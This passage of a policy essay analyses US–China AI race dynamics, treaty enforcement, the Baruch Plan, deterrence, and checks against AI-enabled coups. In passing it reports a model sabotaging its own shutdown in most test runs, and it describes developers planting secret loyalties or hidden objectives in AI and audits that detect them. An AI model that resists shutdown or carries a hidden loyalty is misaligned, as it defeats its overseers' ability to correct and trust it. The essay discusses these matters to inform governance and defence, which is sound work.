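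The paper also gives little space to the possibility that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the cheater. It does report that in one test an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers hadn't told it to allow shutdown. If Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as Roussel and colleagues think they might, secretly racing would no longer look like an easy gain.

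In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an earlier critique on the website Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" means, since people within a single country don't. They add that nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas monitoring AI would require deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant.

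Disagreement about values is a strong objection to a comprehensive specification, but a much weaker one to a ban on automating AI research beyond a certain point, which people with very different values could all support. The objection about access is harder to answer. Machine-checkable proofs might let a country show that it was complying without handing over its code, but nobody can yet prove much about a frontier model. For now, inspectors would have to rely mainly on evidence from chips, electricity use and informants.

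### The cost of holding back alone

McBride and Thierer warn that if the United States accepts new limits, other countries will catch up or overtake it. This is a good argument against unilateral limits, and Roussel and colleagues' model shows that much depends on the size of the lead.

In an even race with σ at 0.1, a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless side then usually wins. For a state with a lead of 0.2, pausing alone lowers the chance of winning from 88% to 62% and cuts the risk of catastrophe to about 6%. In a winner-takes-all race, this leader would pause whatever the follower did if C were above about 1.4, but the follower would race anyway unless C were above about 3.6.

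So restraint by one side can be reasonable for a country with a comfortable lead, but it does very little good when rivals are nearly level. If restraint makes careful contenders fall behind, the winner is more likely to be the one that cared least about restraint, and it may be less willing to limit its own power afterwards.

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues, and the delay doesn't bind any rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That barely slows the race, but the delay may still help if it persuades others that a pause is possible.

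A state can avoid binding itself alone by making its promise conditional. For example, a treaty can be written to take effect only once every major AI power has joined, so that no state is bound before its rivals. But any of those powers can then block the treaty by not joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect, and it has never entered into force because some of them haven't.

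### What happened to the Baruch Plan

The closest historical test is the American attempt in 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. It began with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which argued that inspections alone would fail if countries could run their own nuclear industries. The report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines, run every dangerous plant, and spread the plants among countries so that no state could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory.

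The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added sure punishment for violators and insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto in the Security Council.

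Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building in secret. The Soviet Union also feared losing its veto, because it expected America's friends to outvote it. Meanwhile, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and Soviet scientists continued a crash programme that Stalin had ordered the previous year. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

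The plan failed under conditions that resemble an AI race in important ways. The leader wanted to keep its advantage until the end, the follower expected to catch up, and inspections threatened a secretive state. The follower in an AI race would probably also reject a bargain that cut it off while the leader kept its best models. An agreement reached before anyone has superintelligence would avoid one obstacle, because nobody would have to give up a finished weapon first.

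The danger to the builder also differs. A bomb mainly threatened its builder's enemies, so each side could feel safer by having its own, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its builder as well. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, C was close to zero for a state building its first bomb and may be much higher for a state building superintelligence.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union still refused inspections. When an American envoy promised that inspectors wouldn't spy, Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. But Fearon argues that verification wasn't the main obstacle to a deal, because American leaders also thought they could outlast the Soviet Union. Secretary of State Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not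 be cheaply relinquished".

The superpowers reached agreements when the subject was narrow and each side could check the other from outside. Each could detect the other's nuclear tests in the atmosphere and resume its own, so they banned such tests in 1963. Spy satellites then made it possible to limit missiles and missile defences in 1972. These agreements are encouraging for a narrow AI agreement, but the first came 17 years after Baruch's speech, and an AI race might not leave that much time.

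### Where commitments stand in December 2026

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Elon Musk agreed within hours and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would take similar steps. The article treats the call as a way to protect the companies' market dominance.

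China had a specific reason for suspicion, because the essay also asked Washington not to sell it powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment. China's commerce ministry criticised the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who think American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. It also reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge. Sceptics in each country expect the other country to use safety as a pretext for getting ahead.

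The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could create some of the expertise inspectors would need, but an accord between American companies and their own government does nothing to reassure China.

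Trump has ruled out going much further. He told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Taken at face value, the earlier remark describes a trust dilemma, in which restraint is acceptable if the rival is restrained too.

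Chinese official language has also shifted. An essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as a way for China to write the rules. The Qiushi essay is evidence that some people in the Party take loss of control seriously, which would raise C, but it doesn't offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

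In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both in the G20, but the compact is still a proposed set of principles.

The most direct route would be a deal between Trump and Xi. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted in September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting.

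None of these commitments is a joint specification whose enforcement no party can switch off. Anthropic's delay is the only one that has held back a training run, and Anthropic can end it at will. Fearon's model predicts something like this when states don't expect to be able to enforce a deal: they sign vague agreements, talk about how monitoring might work, or don't bargain at all. An enforced agreement within the next year or two therefore looks unlikely. It would look considerably more likely if the United States and China began arguing over how many inspectors to admit and to which data centres, because governments have little reason to fight over the details of a treaty they expect to be worthless.

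## Are a binding bargain and an open race the only choices?

An enforced agreement between the United States and China looks unlikely soon, so it matters what companies and governments could do without one. The case for binding also assumes that no other option would entrench power less. That may be wrong, since another option could make a single winner less likely or a winner's rule easier to undo. Either change would reduce L, the risk of declining to bind, so a bargain would have less risk to remove.

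### Checks inside a country

Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers, officials and workers to go along with it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways advanced AI could remove that need. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer could give AI a secret loyalty, so that a military robot passes every security test and later turns against the government. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

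They first propose rules. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Contracts would limit what governments could do with the AI they buy, and no one person would command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

Technical measures would enforce the rules. Several people would review the code used to build a model, and separate teams would handle different stages of the work, so that no single insider could plant a loyalty in the model. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places and check it regularly for tampering. Outside auditors would look for hidden goals, which would require deep access. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective. The teams that could examine its training data found the objective,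 but a team that could only query the model did not.

The last group of remedies gives more people the means to stop an abuse. Legislators from all major parties, auditors and the developers' own staff would know what the best systems could do and who was using them. The armed forces would buy AI from several independent projects. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of being compromised by a secret loyalty, and a coup would need two of them. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8%. If all three use the same company's AI to design their systems, one secret loyalty could spread to them all, and the chance rises to 10%.

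These checks would make it harder for one person to take control of what the country had won, and easier for later governments to change course, though they wouldn't stop a country from winning the race. In the earlier example with invented numbers, w was 0.3, e was 0.6 and L was 0.25. Suppose two-thirds of possible winners are democracies, and good checks halve e for them. The average e falls to 0.4 and L falls to 0.19. A bargain with a 15% chance of hardening would then improve on L by only 0.04, compared with 0.10 before. People abroad would gain less from the checks, since voters in the winning democracy might be content to dominate them.

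A legislature can repeal any of these rules, so they entrench very little, but someone trying to seize power would want to repeal them too. Davidson and colleagues think the rules would still help, because many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity came up, and because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. The second reason is weak if the government can take over the supplier.

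Cotra proposes two rules for AI companies. The first would require a company to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Competitors could then use the leader's best AI in their own research, which should narrow the lead, although the leader could still run far more copies. A government in a race would probably forbid sales to its rivals, so the rule would do more to stop a company from winning than to stop a country.

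It also conflicts with caution about dangerous models. Davidson and colleagues would first give AI that is skilled at hacking to the people who protect critical systems, then release it more widely once those people had fixed the weaknesses it found. If the repairs took a month while AI was speeding up research tenfold, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in ten months before its competitors could buy the model.

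Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. An AI that follows whatever law is in force locks in less than one that guards a fixed constitution, because a new legislature can change what the AI does. But a president who controlled the legislature could use such an AI legally. Davidson and colleagues add that some steps towards a coup, such as planting secret loyalties, may be legal already. Cotra thinks a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules.

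### Several competing projects

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes an arrangement close to today's. People and governments around the world buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and some votes, so their governments might feel less need to race.

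Ownership would be much wider than under an American state project, which would leave out nearly 96% of the world's people, but control might stay narrow. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share carries one vote and each top-class share carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares were top-class and the rest ordinary, the top-class holders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like voting rights to be widely spread too, but founders who want to keep control have little reason to agree.

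Bostrom trusts property rights more than treaties, partly because of Britain's experience with the atomic bomb. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law, but the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property.

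Another of Bostrom's cases suggests that compensation may be a poor substitute for control. The US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, and the Supreme Court awarded them $100 million in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign shareholders who lost their say over the first superintelligence would be in a similar position, even if a court eventually awarded them full compensation.

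Strong property rights can also entrench whoever holds them. If one company won the race, the legal barriers Bostrom recommends would make it harder for a later government to take the company over. Governments could still regulate and tax it, short of confiscation. One reader objected that the plan would give founders and early investors extra influence over the future as a reward for making it more dangerous.

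Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Having several reduces the chance that one company will dominate, but not the chance that one country will. It also leaves less time for safety, because a front-runner can pause to test safeguards only if nobody is close behind. Cotra gives the same reason for hesitating about keeping companies level with each other.

An example shows how much extra danger competition could add before it stopped being worthwhile. Suppose that competition between countries as well as companies lowers w from 0.3 to 0.1, which cuts L from 0.25 to 0.15 on the earlier figures. Suppose also that developers with a comfortable lead have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI, which we count as lock-in. The total risk of lock-in with a comfortable leader is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25, or about 0.33. Competition would reduce that total only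 if the chance of losing control stayed below about 21%.

A government could probably end competition within months by merging several companies into a single project. Restoring competition would be much harder if that project already had superintelligence, because it might be able to refuse to be split up.

### Threatening each other's projects

States could also use force to try to prevent a single winner. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a plan that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out earlier that year in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under the plan, if one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would disable its project through covert sabotage or cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. No state would try for such a lead because it would expect this response.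 The main trigger would be a project in which AI did AI research fully autonomously.

Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, so a state could approach the forbidden line without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to strike. For example, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks during 2026, and at no point did this give rivals a clear reason to attack. Rivals may not even know how far a project has got, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability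 Problem*. An attack would also be very risky, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Researchers at RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat of attack loses its project anyway, so it may as well defy the threat and lose the project only if the attack works. If rivals noticed 70% of bids for dominance and their attacks stopped 70% of those, they would stop 49% of all bids. A state that could rebuild and try three times would then succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

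Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack is expensive and slows it down. A state that continued anyway would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. They also don't think a precise line is necessary. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on America's power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

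Timing matters more here than in nuclear deterrence. In the nuclear model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state strikes first only if the prize is worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of trying. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10%, the prize has to be worth 910. Without retaliation, it has to be worth only 10. The paper concludes that deterrence fails in a race to AGI because the loser could never retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer a similar criticism by saying that MAIM relies on stopping a project early, so it doesn't need retaliation. But then the attack has to come in time. A critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while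 Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

If the threats worked, they would greatly lower the chance of a single winner. They would also raise the chance of lock-in without a winner because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, the United States would be accepting the current balance of power. A state under threat would have no vote or amendment procedure, though any state could withdraw its own threat at any time. A mistaken attack could also start a war. If there were a 2% chance of one each year, the chance over ten years would be about 18%.

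Two of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, would rather make countries harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict over AI through resilience, without disrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Fearon's hidden submarines and isolated command systems would serve the same purpose. If a country could survive coming second, a rival's lead would be less decisive and there would be less pressure to race. Resilience locks in very little, because each country can change its own defences, but those defences take years to build.

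### Refusing to race

A country might also decline to race, with or without an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, even if that country cares only about itself. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and revise them in three steps.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Lone racer | Its restrained rival | Both race |
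|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see them | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

The first revision reflects five dangers: misaligned AI could take over, people could misuse AI that obeys them, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could end in collapse, or people could gradually hand power to machines. Solving alignment removes only the first. If each danger had an independent 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and solving alignment would cut it only to about 19%. A race also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

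The second revision reflects doubt about how large a lead must be to be decisive. A project one step ahead may gain little military advantage and might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the project's models or sabotaging its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the payoffs matters. But with the payoffs in the third row, a state never does better by holding back, because racing is just as good if its rival holds back and better if its rival races. Restraint is the better choice only with the benefits of cooperation in the last row, and only if the state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too.

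Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing provokes the other side to race. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of holding back if the state races and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Even with the payoffs in the third row, holding back is then worth 1.8 and racing 1.4. If restraint raised the rival's chance only to 40%, holding back would be worth 1.2 and racing would be better. Restraint without an agreement therefore makes sense only for a country with a lot of influence over its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider cooperation essential, with verification and very strong enforcement, and are unsure whether deterrence is wise. They expect deterrence to be temporary at best, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

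### A leader that slows down

Some people hope that a responsible country or coalition will get ahead and then use its lead to be cautious. A leader three months ahead could stop making its AI more capable for three months without being overtaken. If its AI did research ten times as fast as people and worked only on safety, it could do as much safety research in those three months as people would in thirty. If the leader needed more time than that, it would have to give up its lead or find a way to hold its rivals back.

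The plan makes a single winner more likely because it depends on somebody getting well ahead. It is also very easy to reverse, but only for the leader. A company that voluntarily delays training, as Anthropic did in November, can resume whenever it likes, and so can a government.

Everyone else therefore has to trust the leader, and watching it slow down gives them little reason to. A government that planned to dominate the world would also want time to make sure its AI obeyed it. Suppose outsiders think a leader is equally likely to be well-meaning or ambitious, and that 90% of well-meaning leaders and 60% of ambitious ones would slow down. Seeing the leader slow down should raise the probability they assign to its being well-meaning from 50% to only 60%. If it did something that 90% of well-meaning leaders but only 10% of ambitious ones would do, that probability should rise to 90%.

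*Demonstrating Restraint* considers actions of this second kind. The leader could accept losses that an ambitious government would refuse, or arrange to lose a lot if it broke its word. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, or use hardware that prevents its AI from having certain capabilities. The paper also discusses escrow and AI that degrades automatically, but calls both speculative.

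Most of these measures reassure outsiders only if outsiders can check them and the leader can't quietly undo them. Secrecy would make checking very hard, even for the leader's own officials. Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned about the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died. Britain's experience in 1946 also shows that even a close ally may break its promise to share a decisive technology.

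### Which of these are smaller bargains?

Many of these options need an agreed and enforced rule before rivals can rely on them.

| Option | What one country can do alone | What needs an enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic checks | Pass laws, write contracts and audit its own developers | Assurance that a rival's leaders face similar checks |
| Several competing projects | Refuse to merge its companies and let foreigners invest | A common safety standard, so that careful developers don't fall behind |
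| Deterrence | Spy on rival projects and threaten to disable them | Shared red lines and inspections that prevent mistaken attacks |
| Resilience | Protect its weapons, networks and command systems | Nothing essential |
| A leader that slows down | Pause its own work | Proof that it won't resume in secret or use its lead to dominate |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this about their own proposal. Its simplest forms need no treaty, but the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Something similar is true of competing projects. A government can set a safety standard for its own companies, but it will face pressure to relax the standard if foreign companies ignore it. A leader that gave its rivals the power to stop it from resuming would have made a bargain with them, even if nobody called it a treaty.

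Domestic law and resilience both entrench less than a treaty enforced by machines, so the premise that nothing else does is false as it stands. A country can also begin on either without waiting for its rivals. But neither would stop a determined rival from racing, and the options that might do so become bargains once their supporters try to make them dependable. Some of these bargains would be much smaller than MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI. An agreed red line for automated AI research, for example, would leave votes, profits and most uses of AI alone, so it would do less damage if it became hard to change. It would still work only if each side could catch the other cheating in time.
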